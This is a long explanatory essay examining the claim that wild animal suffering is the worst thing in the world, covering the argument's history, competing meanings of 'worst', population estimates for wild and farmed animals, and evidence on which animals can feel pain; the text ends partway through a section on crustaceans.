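# Is Wild Animal Suffering the Worst Thing in the World? How It Is Ranked Against Human and Farmed-Animal Suffering

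## The argument and what it ranks

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals living outside human control, from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predators. Some philosophers, economists and essayists think it is the worst thing in the world, worse than war, poverty, human disease or factory farming. Their main reason is that wild animals vastly outnumber people and livestock, and a large share of them die young and painfully. The idea now has enough followers that the philosophers Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, ask what it could mean for conservation, which has looked after species and ecosystems rather than individual animals.

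An animal is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it. The total suffering of a group is the sum of its members' suffering, without subtracting any happiness. The net balance of a life or group is its happiness minus its suffering. A group can have an enormous amount of suffering and still have a positive net balance, as a large, mostly contented city does.

### The simple argument

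Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, gave the claim its plainest form in early 2025. He starts with an injured deer by the road, in great pain, whom a passer-by could help at small cost. It would be callous, he thinks, to say that her pain doesn't matter because a bear caused it. But if her pain matters, so does that of every other wild animal, and there are a great many of them. Cut down to its steps, the argument runs:

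1. Pain is bad because of how it feels to the one who has it.
2. Nature contains more pain than anything else in the world does.
3. So the pain in nature is the worst thing in the world.

Adelstein calls the first step the hurtfulness thesis and defends it by arguing against rival views. For example, if pain were bad only in intelligent creatures, a baby's pain would hardly count.

The second step does the ranking. Adelstein's own summary is more modest than his conclusion: pain is bad, nature contains huge amounts of it, so the pain in nature is very bad. War and malaria are very bad too, so "worst" needs a comparison, and he supplies one as an estimate. Wild animals, he writes, probably suffer more in a few weeks than humans have in their whole history. (Later in the same essay the few weeks have become a few months.)

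Four more premises have to hold before the conclusion follows.

- Most wild animals are sentient. Otherwise a count of animals is not a count of sufferers.
- Their pain is intense enough. A quintillion creatures that each feel almost nothing might add up to less than a few billion that feel a great deal.
- Pains in different individuals add up. Philosophers call this aggregation: many harms, each to a different individual, make one total that can outweigh a larger harm to a single one.
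- "Wild animal suffering" counts as one thing, to set beside other things such as malaria or war.

Adelstein argues for the first two premises, though outside the three steps. He says that even a 10% chance that fish can suffer would be enough for their expected suffering (the amount multiplied by the probability that it exists) to dwarf that of humans. For readers who think only mammals and birds have feelings, he says that wild animal suffering is still "very serious", which is a weaker claim than the one he set out to prove. He gives the other two premises much less attention. Someone who thinks that injustice or early death can be bad apart from pain will also notice a fifth premise, that only suffering counts in the ranking.

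### Where the argument comes from

The ranking is older than the movement to reduce wild animal suffering, and its first clear statement came from a critic. In 1984 the environmental philosopher Mark Sagoff wrote that the misery of animals in nature "makes every other form of suffering pale in comparison", and that Mother Nature made Frank Perdue, the American chicken magnate, look like a saint. He was raising a problem for animal advocates. He suggested, ironically, that if suffering is what counts, the national parks ought to become farms.

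Nearly everyone writing on the subject since 1995 has quoted a passage from *River Out of Eden*, published that year by the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. He called the yearly total of suffering in nature "beyond all decent contemplation". In the minute it took him to write the sentence, he said, thousands of animals were being eaten alive, fleeing, starving or being eaten from within by parasites. Any time of plenty would only let the population grow until starvation returned. Dawkins describes how much suffering there is in nature and why it persists, but he does not compare it with any other suffering.

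In the same year, the welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1995), in *Towards Welfare Biology*, proposed a scientific field that would ask which species can feel, whether their lives are good or bad on balance, and how they might go better. Using a model of how evolution balances enjoyment against suffering, he concluded that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. This conclusion does not rank wild animal suffering against human troubles. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, found an error in the model, and the corrected version leaves the balance undecided. Ng told an interviewer in Reducing Suffering's *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering* that the 1995 paper mattered more than all his work in economics put together, judged by what it might do to reduce suffering.

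Brian Tomasik turned the idea into a programme for activists. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2009), now on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, he begins by observing that wild animals far outnumber those on farms, in laboratories and in homes, and infers that animal advocates should consider shifting their attention to wild ones. He also wrote that people picture lions and gazelles when they should picture much smaller animals, such as ants, tiny fish and copepods (minute marine crustaceans).

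A year later, the philosopher Jeff McMahan asked in a newspaper article whether it would be good to rid the world of predators if the ecosystem could bear it, which set off a debate on Oxford's practical-ethics blog. Toby Ord, in the Uehiro Centre's *Trying to get to the bigger moral picture*, thought the hypothetical had distracted people from the larger point. Since there are at least thousands of wild animals for each human, he wrote, their suffering might well outweigh ours even if each of them suffers less. A commenter doubted this, arguing that several billion people have more sentience than all other species combined. Ord replied that there are about a billion insects per person, and that if insects count at all they probably count at least a billionth as much as a human, though he added that it was not clear they could suffer. Most later debates also involve a vast number of animals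 and an unknown weight for each.

Two friends of Tomasik then tried to write the argument up as a formal paper, and he posted their unfinished draft, *The Case for Reducing Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015). Its two premises are that wild animals experience most of the world's suffering and that we have a duty to relieve suffering unless something defeats that duty. It concludes that we have a duty to relieve wild animals' suffering. The draft splits the first premise into three questions that still organise the subject: how many wild animals there are, which of them can suffer, and how much an average one suffers. It makes rough headway on the first, but has "xxx" where the total should be. Its list of possible interventions includes Sagoff's mock proposal about the national parks.

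Ole Martin Moen published a version of this argument in *The ethics of wild animal suffering* (2016). He considers only mammals and birds, because their ability to suffer is the least disputed, and finds roughly 25 times as many in the wild as in captivity. He concludes that most of the suffering on Earth "almost certainly" happens in wild nature, even if a wild animal on average suffers less than a captive one. He compares wild animals with captive ones but doesn't estimate human suffering, so extending his conclusion to all suffering on Earth relies on the number of animals alone.

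In May 2025 Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2025), narrowed his claim from wild animals to insects. In *Thinking Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Deal In The World Is Surprisingly Intuitive*, he called insect suffering by far the worst thing in the world. By "insects" he meant arthropods that might plausibly be conscious, including spiders, crabs and shrimp, and he put their number at about 100 million per human. A later post, *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering*, returns to wild animals in general and calls every other present issue "a rounding error in comparison".

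Over forty years, the typical sufferer in the argument has changed from a lion cub to a fly. This has strengthened the premise about numbers and weakened the premise about sentience. Moen's mammals and birds almost certainly feel pain, but different assumptions could erase the margin by which they outnumber humans and livestock. Arthropods outnumber humans and livestock by too much for such assumptions to matter, but it is less certain that they feel pain.

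### What "worst" can mean

"Worst" has at least five meanings in these writings, and different things can be worst under each. In Adelstein's three steps it means the largest total suffering. Ng was interested in the net balance, and his definitions make the difference exact. Let *a*(*t*) be how an animal feels at time *t*, positive when it feels good, negative when it feels bad and zero when it is neutral. Plot that as a curve over the animal's life. The area above the neutral line is its enjoyment, *E*, and the area below is its suffering, *S*. What Ng calls welfare is the integral of the curve:

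*W* = ∫ *a*(*t*) d*t* = *E* − *S*

To get the total suffering of a group, add up *S* over its members. To get the net balance, add up *E* − *S*. Here are some invented figures, in arbitrary units:

| Group | Enjoyment | Suffering | Net balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 1,000 | 900 | +100 |
| Humans | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Farmed animals | 5 | 60 | −55 |

By these numbers, wild animals have by far the most suffering but also the best balance, while farmed animals have the worst balance. The table could therefore support calling nature either the worst thing in the world or the best, depending on whether it is ranked by total suffering or by balance.

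Writers often confuse the two. A reader commenting on Freitas-Groff's *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer* (2019) complained that "more suffering than happiness" sounds like a plain description, while "suffering predominates" often carries a moral judgement, and that writers switch between them without saying so. The same confusion was behind the liveliest objection to Adelstein's early-2025 essay. An online critic told him that he had left out the good in animals' lives. A tadpole may be eaten within weeks, the critic said, but it first spends over a million seconds swimming, feeding and growing in warm water, and only a handful of seconds dying. By that count, life in nature looked clearly positive.

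Adelstein answered that his claim does not depend on animals suffering more than they are happy. He thinks human suffering is very serious even though he thinks most human lives are good. He also believes that most wild lives are bad, and defends that view separately in *Most animals have bad lives*, but he is right that a ranking by total suffering does not depend on it.

If pleasure outweighs pain in the wild, then nature is not bad overall. Ord guessed in 2010 that it does, and concluded that most of what is good in the world, as well as most of what is bad, might be found among nonhuman animals.

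Matt Ball (2025), an animal advocate, applies "worst" to the single worst-off individual. He holds that only individuals suffer, that a sum over individuals is an illusion, and that whoever is suffering worst right now is the most morally important. He also holds that the simplest conscious creatures cannot suffer as badly as the most complex ones. Together, these views rule out insects as the worst off, however many there are. Other wild animals could still qualify, because a large population gives more chances for some individual to suffer extremely, and a mammal dying slowly of an infected wound may be as badly off as almost anyone. But the ranking would then depend on how intense the worst cases are, and population size would be a poor guide to it.

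"Worst" can also mean the gravest wrong. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, called industrial animal agriculture one of "the worst industries that our species has ever built", and he objects partly because people cause this harm when they don't need to. When a fish larva starves, nobody is inflicting the harm. Moen compares being hit on the head by a rock that a man throws with being hit by the same rock in an avalanche. Either way your head hurts for two days, and the injury is equally bad, but only the man has done anything wrong. Factory farming is therefore a much more natural candidate than nature for the gravest wrong, unless failing to help also counts as a wrong. Moen thinks it can, and he calls caring only about suffering that humans cause "the second anthropocentrism".

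Last, "worst" can mean the most urgent task. In a conversation published as Bet On It's *Ethics and Insecticide*, Adelstein asks the philosopher Michael Huemer whether how we treat bugs is the most important moral priority of all. That is a different question from how much bugs suffer. An enormous evil that nobody can reduce is not urgent in practice, and Adelstein concedes in the early essay that the case for acting requires showing that something can be done. Neglect matters too. Grilo (2025), in *Wild animal suffering is super neglected compared with factory-farming*, ranks problems by the welfare lost to them and then looks separately at how much money people spend on each.

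### Two choices that come before any data

Even if "worst" means the largest total suffering, the answer depends on the period considered. Animals have existed for more than half a billion years, humans for about three hundred thousand, and factory farms for roughly a century. Over all of history, then, farmed animals account for very little of the total, and wild animals' suffering is far larger relative to that of the other groups than it is today. Farmed animals' share is largest if only the present is counted, because there have never been so many of them.

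The future could overturn both rankings. In *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, Magnus Vinding describes someone who wants to reduce suffering and starts with human poverty. The number of animals leads them to factory farming and then to wild animals, until they realise that possible future suffering might be larger still. Tomasik made that last move in 2009. In the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he wrote that the suffering in nature now is small compared with what our descendants might do for good or ill, for example by seeding other planets with life or running simulations whose creatures can feel. Adelstein's "rounding error" remark covers only present issues.

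Time also matters because the number of animals alive at one moment, the standing population, can be very different from the number that die in a year. An adult horn fly lives two to four weeks, so a steady population of adults turns over about seventeen times a year, while fewer than one person in a hundred dies each year. Counting yearly deaths instead of the standing population therefore multiplies the ratio of horn flies to people by about two thousand. Either count is valid, but both sides of a comparison have to use the same one.

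The ranking also depends on how suffering is grouped. Grilo's list, in rising order of welfare lost, is global warming, epidemics and pandemics, conflicts, factory farming, and wild animal suffering. It separates human problems by cause but combines every wild species and every cause of their suffering into one item. Grilo also estimates that the human welfare lost to malaria in 2020 equals 0.0576 seconds of wild animal suffering, which compares one disease in one species with all causes of suffering across all wild animals. The list could instead have separate entries for ant starvation, parasites of fish, or winter deaths of songbirds.

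Adelstein's first premise makes the question harder to answer. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, then whether the sufferer lives outside human control makes no difference to how bad its pain is, and "wild" marks no moral boundary. Suffering could equally well be grouped by cause. A category for parasites would include both a child with malaria and a caterpillar with a wasp larva inside it, and a category for harm that no one inflicts would include most human disease. Grouping all wild animals together may also hide a good deal of variety. In *All of Bentham's Bulldog's Comments + Replies*, Adelstein allows that elephants plausibly live mostly good lives. He thinks the most numerous animals are the ones with bad lives, so "small short-lived animals" would be closer to what he means.

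The larger the gap between two causes, the less it matters how they are grouped. There are about 31.6 million seconds in a year, so Grilo's figure makes a year of wild animal suffering about 550 million times as large as the malaria toll. If that suffering were divided into a million equal causes, each would still be about 550 times as large as the malaria toll. If his estimates are anywhere near right, no reasonable regrouping would put malaria ahead.

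Under cautious assumptions, the ranking can depend on how suffering is divided. *The Case for Reducing Wild-Animal Suffering* puts the number of wild land mammals at a little over ten times the number of humans. Suppose only mammals feel anything and each suffers as much as a person. If the wild mammals' suffering is divided into twenty causes, the average cause accounts for less suffering than the human total, so "all human suffering" now tops the list. This happens only because wild-animal suffering was divided and human suffering was not. Dividing both by the same rule restores the original gap, and I think an honest ranking requires at least that.

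### Living every life in turn

Adelstein's most persuasive device is a thought experiment in which, after your death, you have to live the life of every creature on Earth, one after another. He says you would spend millions of times more days as a wild animal than as a human, and would care about almost nothing except how those days went. He argues that if you would regard a problem as by far the most serious in the world once you had to live its victims' lives, then it is the most serious. In May 2025 Bentham's Bulldog added a second version, in which you are a randomly chosen organism behind a veil of ignorance, with a nearly 100% chance of being an insect.

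The test is good at removing partiality, since someone who expects to be the shrimp has no reason to discount its pain just because it is a shrimp's. But the result depends partly on the test's assumptions.

The thought experiment counts days, but the argument depends on how much suffering those days contain. A day as a springtail and a day as a person with a kidney stone take the same amount of time, but they may differ enormously in how much they hurt. If a springtail feels nothing, there is no experience to live through, and its days drop out of the sequence. So the thought experiment cannot show whether small animals suffer, or how much, because running it requires knowing that already.

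The two versions also weigh animals differently. Living every life in sequence gives more weight to long lives, because they take up more of the total time. The veil of ignorance gives every individual equal weight, so a fish larva that lives three days counts as much as a woman who lives to ninety. Species that produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early (biologists call them r-selected), therefore count for more behind the veil than in the sequence of lives.

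Anyone living all those lives would feel the pleasures as well as the pains. Adelstein partly acknowledges this when he writes that the "agony and pleasures" of nearby insects would drown out every other sensation for a person who could feel them. If the critic with the tadpoles is right, such a person would look forward to most of those lives. The test supports Ord's claim that most of what matters happens to wild animals, but it takes a further argument to show that what happens to them is mostly bad, or that their suffering should count without their happiness.

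Ball would object to the setup, which strings all the lives together into one subject who undergoes everything. Within a single life, it is natural to add a pain on Monday to a pain on Tuesday, but in the real world no one undergoes the total. For Ball each consciousness is "a universe unto itself", so imagining such a traveller assumes the sum whose existence he denies. The picture illustrates aggregation vividly but gives people who reject it no new reason to change their minds.

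The result of imagining one person living every life also depends on which animals are included. Under the May essay, a commenter named Henry Howard asked why Adelstein had not written the same piece about mites, earthworms or krill. Mites and krill are arthropods, so Adelstein's broad sense of "insect" might cover them, but worms are not arthropods. Nematodes, which are tiny roundworms, are the most numerous animals on Earth. If they can feel anything at all, a person who lived every life would spend most of the time as a nematode and only a small part of it as an insect.

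## Counting the animals

The share of that imagined sequence of lives spent as a nematode, an ant or a sparrow depends on how many of each there are. Biologists estimate these numbers from samples. They either count the animals on a small patch and multiply by the area of similar habitat, or estimate the total weight of a group and divide by the weight of one animal. Both methods extrapolate from a few hundred study sites to the whole planet, and errors of a factor of ten are common. The totals are therefore given as powers of ten, such as 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) and 10¹⁸ (a billion billion).

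### Density times area

Tomasik's estimate for reptiles, on his website Reducing Suffering, makes a good worked example because every step is visible. Ishwar, Chellam and Kumar, whom he cites, searched plots of 25 square metres on a rainforest floor in India and found 0.256 reptiles per plot, or about 10,000 per square kilometre. Figures for a forest in Puerto Rico come to 3.5 reptiles per square metre, or 3.5 million per square kilometre. Tomasik rounds these to a range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ and multiplies by the world's 14.49 million square kilometres of tropical woodland and forest:

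10⁴ × 1.449 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹

10⁶ × 1.449 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³

That gives between 100 billion and 10 trillion reptiles. He counts none on the other 89% of the land because reptiles need warmth, but he extends his final range to 100 trillion in case that is too strict. He uses the same densities and area for amphibians, so he gets the same result. He calls all of these amateur estimates.

The weak point is the choice of plots, since ecologists who study lizards tend to go where the lizards are. An argument about mammals shows how much this can matter. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, collected estimates of the total population of 392 land species and trained a model on them to fill in another 4,413. Bats make up two-thirds of the individuals. According to Scientific American, the team's head counts are almost 56 billion bats and 25 billion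 rodents, which implies about 84 billion wild land mammals, or ten per person. (The team left out the house mouse and two species of rat, which live largely off humans.)

The ecologist Luca Santini and two colleagues objected that it would be better to multiply local densities by each species' range. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered that they had considered this method and it gave absurd results. Its estimate for the blue wildebeest, one of the best-monitored species in the world, was ten times too high, and it implied that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber Australians twenty to one. If lizard plots have the same upward bias, the true number of reptiles is probably nearer the bottom of Tomasik's range than the top.

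Tomasik had already faced this objection to his own estimate of 10¹¹ to 10¹² wild mammals. A blogger, K. Venkateshan, corrected for the bias and estimated 25.4 billion wild mammals and fewer than 2 billion wild birds. Tomasik replied that he had seen rabbits, a woodchuck and chipmunks from a window in rural New York in July 2019. He guessed that there were ten wild mammals for each rural person, which gives 34 billion before counting any in wilderness. Greenspoon and colleagues' figure is higher than both of these mammal estimates and just below Tomasik's original range.

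The estimated number of birds depends heavily on whether one reports the median or the mean. Callaghan, Nakagawa and Cornwell (2021), in *Global abundance estimates for 9,700 bird species*, calibrated amateur sightings from the website eBird against expert density estimates for 724 species, then extended the result to nearly all other species. The median of their distribution for the total is about 50 billion birds, and the mean is about 428 billion.

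The gap arises because each species has a lopsided range of possible numbers, with a long upper tail. Ecologists usually model this as a log-normal distribution, whose mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures how uncertain the estimate is on a logarithmic scale. A species with a median of one million and σ = 2 could plausibly number anything from 20,000 to 50 million, and its mean is 7.4 million. Talis, Che-Castaldo and Lynch (2023), in *Difficulties in summing log-normal distributions for abundance and potential solutions*, point out that adding up thousands of such species drags the total towards the means. They regard the resulting figure as unreasonably large and prefer a total that matches the sum of the medians. They may be right that the tails mostly reflect the model's ignorance. But anyone who wants an expected amount of suffering needs the mean, and here that choice is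 worth a factor of eight. An older estimate by Gaston and colleagues, from bird densities on each type of land, came to 87 billion breeding birds. This makes 50 billion look a little low and 428 billion rather high.

The method has the most data and gives the largest results for soil animals. For *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues gathered about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. They averaged the densities within each biome (a broad type of habitat, such as desert or boreal forest) and multiplied each average by the biome's area. Densities ranged from about 1,000 animals per square metre in deserts to 200,000 in boreal forests. This gave a total of 10¹⁹ soil arthropods, with a range of half to twice that. They warn that the samples come disproportionately from rich countries and from seasons when the animals are plentiful.

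The figure it replaces was based on much less evidence. In 1960 the entomologist C. B. Williams took soil counts of 5 to 10 "insects" per square centimetre from a single English research station and multiplied them by the Earth's land area, which gave about 8 × 10¹⁸. He thought cold regions might make this too high, so he settled on 10¹⁸ as a working hypothesis, and writers have repeated that figure ever since.

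Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, traced the first published estimate of the number of ants, 10¹⁵, to a children's book from 1983. Later authors got 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁷ by assuming that ants made up 1% or 10% of Williams's estimate for all insects. In 2022 Schultheiss and colleagues used samples of leaf litter to estimate 2 × 10¹⁶ ants, about 2.5 million per person. Fayle and Klimes think this is low, partly because tree-dwelling ants are hard to sample. Researchers count them by fogging the canopy with insecticide and collecting the ants that fall. At one site, fogging from the ground yielded 40 ants per square metre, and fogging every layer of the canopy yielded 806. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that there are 5 × 10¹⁶ ants outside the trees alone.

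### Weight divided by body weight

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of every major group of living things in tonnes of carbon and gives rough numbers of individuals. It estimates that fish contain 0.7 billion tonnes of carbon and number about 10¹⁵. That gives an average of 0.7 grams of carbon per fish, or about 4 grams of live weight, which is believable if most fish are tiny. Bristlemouths, which are finger-length deep-sea fish, may alone number 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.

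The same division can supply a figure for termites. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the world's termites weigh about 100 million tonnes dry, and that the average soil ant weighs 0.84 milligrams dry. If a termite weighs about as much as an ant, then

10¹⁴ g ÷ 0.00084 g ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ termites.

As a check, dividing their 25 million tonnes of ants by the same body weight gives 3 × 10¹⁶ ants, well within the range they found by counting.

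Farmed fish, shrimp and insects also need this method, because producers report them by the tonne. Fish farms produce about 60 million tonnes of fish a year. At half a kilogram each, that is 120 billion fish, and if they live about a year on average, roughly the same number are alive at any time. Farmed shrimp and insects are smaller and live for weeks or months, and similar reasoning gives around 10¹¹ of each alive at any time. All three figures are order-of-magnitude estimates.

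### The figures

All of these are standing populations.

| Group | Alive at one time | Source | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8 × 10⁹ | National censuses | A few percent |
| Livestock on land | 2.4 to 3 × 10¹⁰ | UN data for 2007, in Reducing Suffering; upper figure uses a higher count of chickens | Tens of percent |
| Farmed fish | ~10¹¹ | Tonnage ÷ body weight | Factor of two or more |
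| Farmed shrimp | ~10¹¹ | Tonnage ÷ body weight | Factor of several |
| Farmed insects | ~10¹¹ | Tonnage ÷ body weight | Factor of several |
| Wild land mammals | 8 × 10¹⁰ | Greenspoon and colleagues | Other estimates run from 2.5 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹² |
| Wild birds | 5 × 10¹⁰ | Callaghan and colleagues | Mean is 4.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Reptiles | 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ | Reducing Suffering | Factor of 1,000 |
| Amphibians | 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ | Reducing Suffering | Factor of 1,000 |
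| Wild fish | 10¹⁵ | Bar-On and colleagues | Tomasik's range starts at 10¹³ |
| Ants | 2 to 5 × 10¹⁶ | Schultheiss and colleagues; Rosenberg and colleagues | 1 to 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Termites | ~10¹⁷ | Weight from Rosenberg and colleagues ÷ an ant's body weight | Factor of several |
| All soil arthropods | 10¹⁹ | Rosenberg and colleagues | 0.5 to 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Marine arthropods | 10²⁰ | Bar-On and colleagues | Factor of ten or more |
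| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | Van den Hoogen and colleagues (2019) | ± 0.64 × 10²⁰ |

Van den Hoogen and colleagues counted only nematodes in surface soils. Bar-On and colleagues put all nematodes at about 10²¹.

### Where counts go wrong

The commonest mistake is to set one side's yearly deaths against the other's standing population. In a steady population a simple rule links the two:

number alive = deaths per year × average lifespan in years

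Farmed and wild populations should be compared by the number of animals alive at one time. American farms killed about 9.2 billion broiler chickens in 2010, but only about 1.1 billion were alive at once because a broiler lives about six weeks. Worldwide, farmers slaughtered some 65 billion land animals that year, but the number to compare with the 84 billion living wild mammals is the 24 to 30 billion farmed animals alive at once. Estimating that number from slaughter figures requires accurate lifespans. When Tomasik applied American lifespans to the whole world, he got about 10 billion chickens, half the number in the UN's records, possibly because chickens elsewhere live longer.

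More than 95% of the 10¹⁹ soil arthropods are mites and springtails, which are not insects, though people also read the figure as ten quintillion insects. (Williams counted springtails as insects, as zoologists then did.) That leaves at most 5 × 10¹⁷ other soil arthropods, including ants, termites, beetle larvae, spiders and woodlice. Above-ground insects are far fewer, so they change the total little. Ord's billion insects per person is therefore about right for soil arthropods, but insects in the strict sense number perhaps 60 million per person. This matters to the argument because the evidence about feeling in bees or flies may not apply to mites.

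A typical land animal is tiny and lives in cold northern soil. Potapov, Guerra and colleagues (2023), in *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*, found a median of about 131,000 springtails per square metre in tundra and about 5,800 in tropical forest. Sub-Arctic soils hold 38% of soil nematodes.

Weight can also mislead as a measure of how many animals there are. Our World in Data reports that wild species make up only 5% of the world's mammals by biomass, and domesticated mammals outweigh wild land mammals 30 to 1. But there are about 84 billion wild mammals and only 4.5 billion farmed ones, because a cow weighs as much as many thousands of bats. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a newer study from the same research group, finds that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half, but this is little evidence that there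 are fewer of them.

Population counts can also miss young that die within days. As an invented example, suppose a bay holds 1,000 adult fish, half of them female, and each female's eggs produce a million larvae a year that live three days on average. A trawl survey would find the 1,000 adults. A plankton net, averaged over the year, would find about 4 million larvae (500 million × 3 ÷ 365), and about 500 million would die each year. Real surveys also leave out the young. Gaston and colleagues counted only breeding birds, and Fayle and Klimes note that future ant counts still need to include the brood. If most of the suffering lies in early death, the standing population is a poor guide to it, and birth rates are needed too.

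### How far the wild outnumbers the farmed

There are about 134 billion wild mammals and birds and about 30 billion livestock, a ratio of between four and five to one. Moen's ratio of 25 to 1 now looks too high. The ratio rises to about 17 to 1 with the mean estimate for birds and falls to roughly 1 to 1 with Venkateshan's figures. Venkateshan's figure for birds is almost certainly too low, since Callaghan and colleagues estimate that there are 2.9 billion house sparrows and starlings alone.

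Land livestock are outnumbered about 30,000 to 1 by wild fish, 300 million to 1 by soil arthropods, and 15 billion to 1 by soil nematodes. Adding farmed fish, shrimp and insects makes the farmed total roughly ten times larger, which cuts each ratio by about a factor of ten. Farmed animals then outnumber wild mammals and birds, though if farmed shrimp are counted, wild shrimp should be too.

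## Judging which animals can suffer

The largest of those ratios come from fish, soil arthropods and nematodes, the animals whose capacity to feel is least certain. Animals cannot describe their experience, so researchers infer it from their nervous systems and behaviour. That inference is fairly safe for a mouse, but there is almost nothing to base it on for a springtail.

### Detecting damage and feeling pain

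Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli, usually by specialised nerve cells. Pain is the unpleasant feeling that often goes with it. Nociception can occur without pain. Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, gives the example of people with a completely severed spinal cord, in whom an electric shock to the foot still makes the ankle flex even though they do not feel it.

So a flinch proves little, and researchers look for behaviour too flexible to be a reflex. In 2020 the UK government asked the philosopher Jonathan Birch to lead a study of which animals it should regard as sentient. His team settled on eight criteria (*Six-legged suffering*, The Biologist). Some are anatomical, such as having damage detectors that connect to brain regions that combine information from several sources. The others are mostly tests of behaviour. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) say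 in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* that each criterion an animal meets makes pain more likely. However, each of the usual tests has a weakness.

- Trading pain against reward. An animal that puts up with more harm for better food must be weighing the two somewhere in its nervous system. But weighing may not require feeling, and even nematodes, with about 300 nerve cells, can do it.
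- Tending wounds. Rubbing or guarding an injury for several minutes is too prolonged and too well aimed for a reflex. If the injury is chemical, though, the animal may only be cleaning itself.
- Responding to painkillers. A local anaesthetic silences nerves, so it would also stop a response that nobody felt. Other drugs may simply sedate. Morphine seemed to dull pain in crabs until Barr and Elwood gave it to shore crabs and saw them go limp and stop responding to anything, as Elwood (2021), in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, describes.
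- Learning to avoid harm. Very simple systems can learn. Adamo cites a cockroach's leg, still attached to a cluster of about 1,000 nerve cells but not to a brain, which showed something like the "learned helplessness" of dogs that can't escape a shock.

An animal that passes all four has more than reflexes, but complicated processing without any feeling could still produce its responses. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau makes this argument in The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*. People with blindsight report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they avoid obstacles there and learn to react to threats.

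Observers can also miss real suffering. Birch told the podcast 80,000 Hours about Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors believed she was in a vegetative state and gave her no pain relief. She later recovered and described what she had felt. Specialists reviewing such diagnoses have estimated that around 40% are wrong. If doctors can miss pain in a human patient, an animal that fails a test may still feel pain.

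No theory of consciousness has been proven, so none can settle these cases. Birch gives no current theory more than a 50% chance of being right. The main disagreement is over whether feeling depends on the cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, or whether simple feelings can also arise in the much older midbrain. Fish have a midbrain but no mammalian-style cortex, and bees have a structure with a similar function to the midbrain.

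### Mammals, birds and fish

Chickens have passed one of the most demanding tests for suffering. Danbury and colleagues (2000) taught lame and healthy broilers to tell apart two coloured feeds, one containing the painkiller carprofen, and then let them choose. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the lamer they were, the more of their diet it made up. This is hard to explain unless the drug relieved something that bothered them.

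Lau says he would like to believe that other mammals and birds are conscious, but he calls the evidence suggestive and far from definitive. He adds that some well-known scientists, such as Joseph LeDoux, doubt that even rodents are conscious. Human babies couldn't meet his demanding standard of proof either, since they can't report what they experience. Surgeons performed major operations on infants without anaesthesia until the 1980s.

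In the classic experiment on fish pain, Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected acetic acid into the lips of one group of rainbow trout, bee venom into a second and saline into a third, and only handled a fourth. All four groups breathed faster and stopped feeding, but the acid and venom groups did so for longer. Those two groups also rocked from side to side on their fins, and the acid group rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank wall. In later experiments morphine and a local anaesthetic reduced the rocking and rubbing.

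Another experiment is harder to dismiss as irritation. Trout normally keep away from unfamiliar objects. After an acid injection they no longer did, as though distracted, but trout that received morphine with the acid kept away as usual. Fish also weigh avoiding electric shocks against getting food and staying near a companion. However, Atlantic cod with acid in their lips did not rub them.

Brian Key's *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016) is the best-known sceptical case. Key argues that pain in humans depends on a cortex with a particular layered structure and dense internal connections. Fish have no such cortex, so he concludes that they don't feel pain, however they behave.

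The 2026 review *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* reports that critics of this type of argument reply that consciousness may come from patterns of connection, which different brains could produce in different places. Birds don't have a mammalian neocortex either, and few people now doubt that they feel pain. Key is right about the anatomy, but his conclusion also requires that only one kind of brain tissue can produce feeling, and nobody has shown that. I think the trout evidence makes pain in fish more likely than not. Anyone who accepts that fish feel pain has little reason to exclude reptiles and amphibians, which are more closely related to mammals and birds than fish are.

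### Crabs, prawns and adult insects

Elwood and his colleagues used the trout design to test prawns. They brushed one antenna with a local anaesthetic or seawater, and then with an irritant (acetic acid or sodium hydroxide) or seawater again. Prawns groomed the treated antenna much more than the other, and the anaesthetic reduced the grooming. Another team used hydrochloric acid on three species of prawn and saw no such behaviour.

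Hermit crabs provide stronger evidence, because their response to electric shocks is not a simple reflex. They live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds to others. When Elwood's group gave them small shocks inside their shells, the crabs left less-favoured shells at lower voltages than favoured ones, and they were less likely to leave if the water smelled of a predator. Shocked crabs that stayed put were quicker than unshocked crabs to move into a new shell up to a day later.

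Critics have called this work "faith-based research" and said it rests on a few small, disputed studies. Elwood answers that he has published 13 experiments averaging about 92 animals each, and that a key aim of the critics is to prevent changes to fishing practices. The British government was persuaded, and its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers crabs, lobsters and octopuses.

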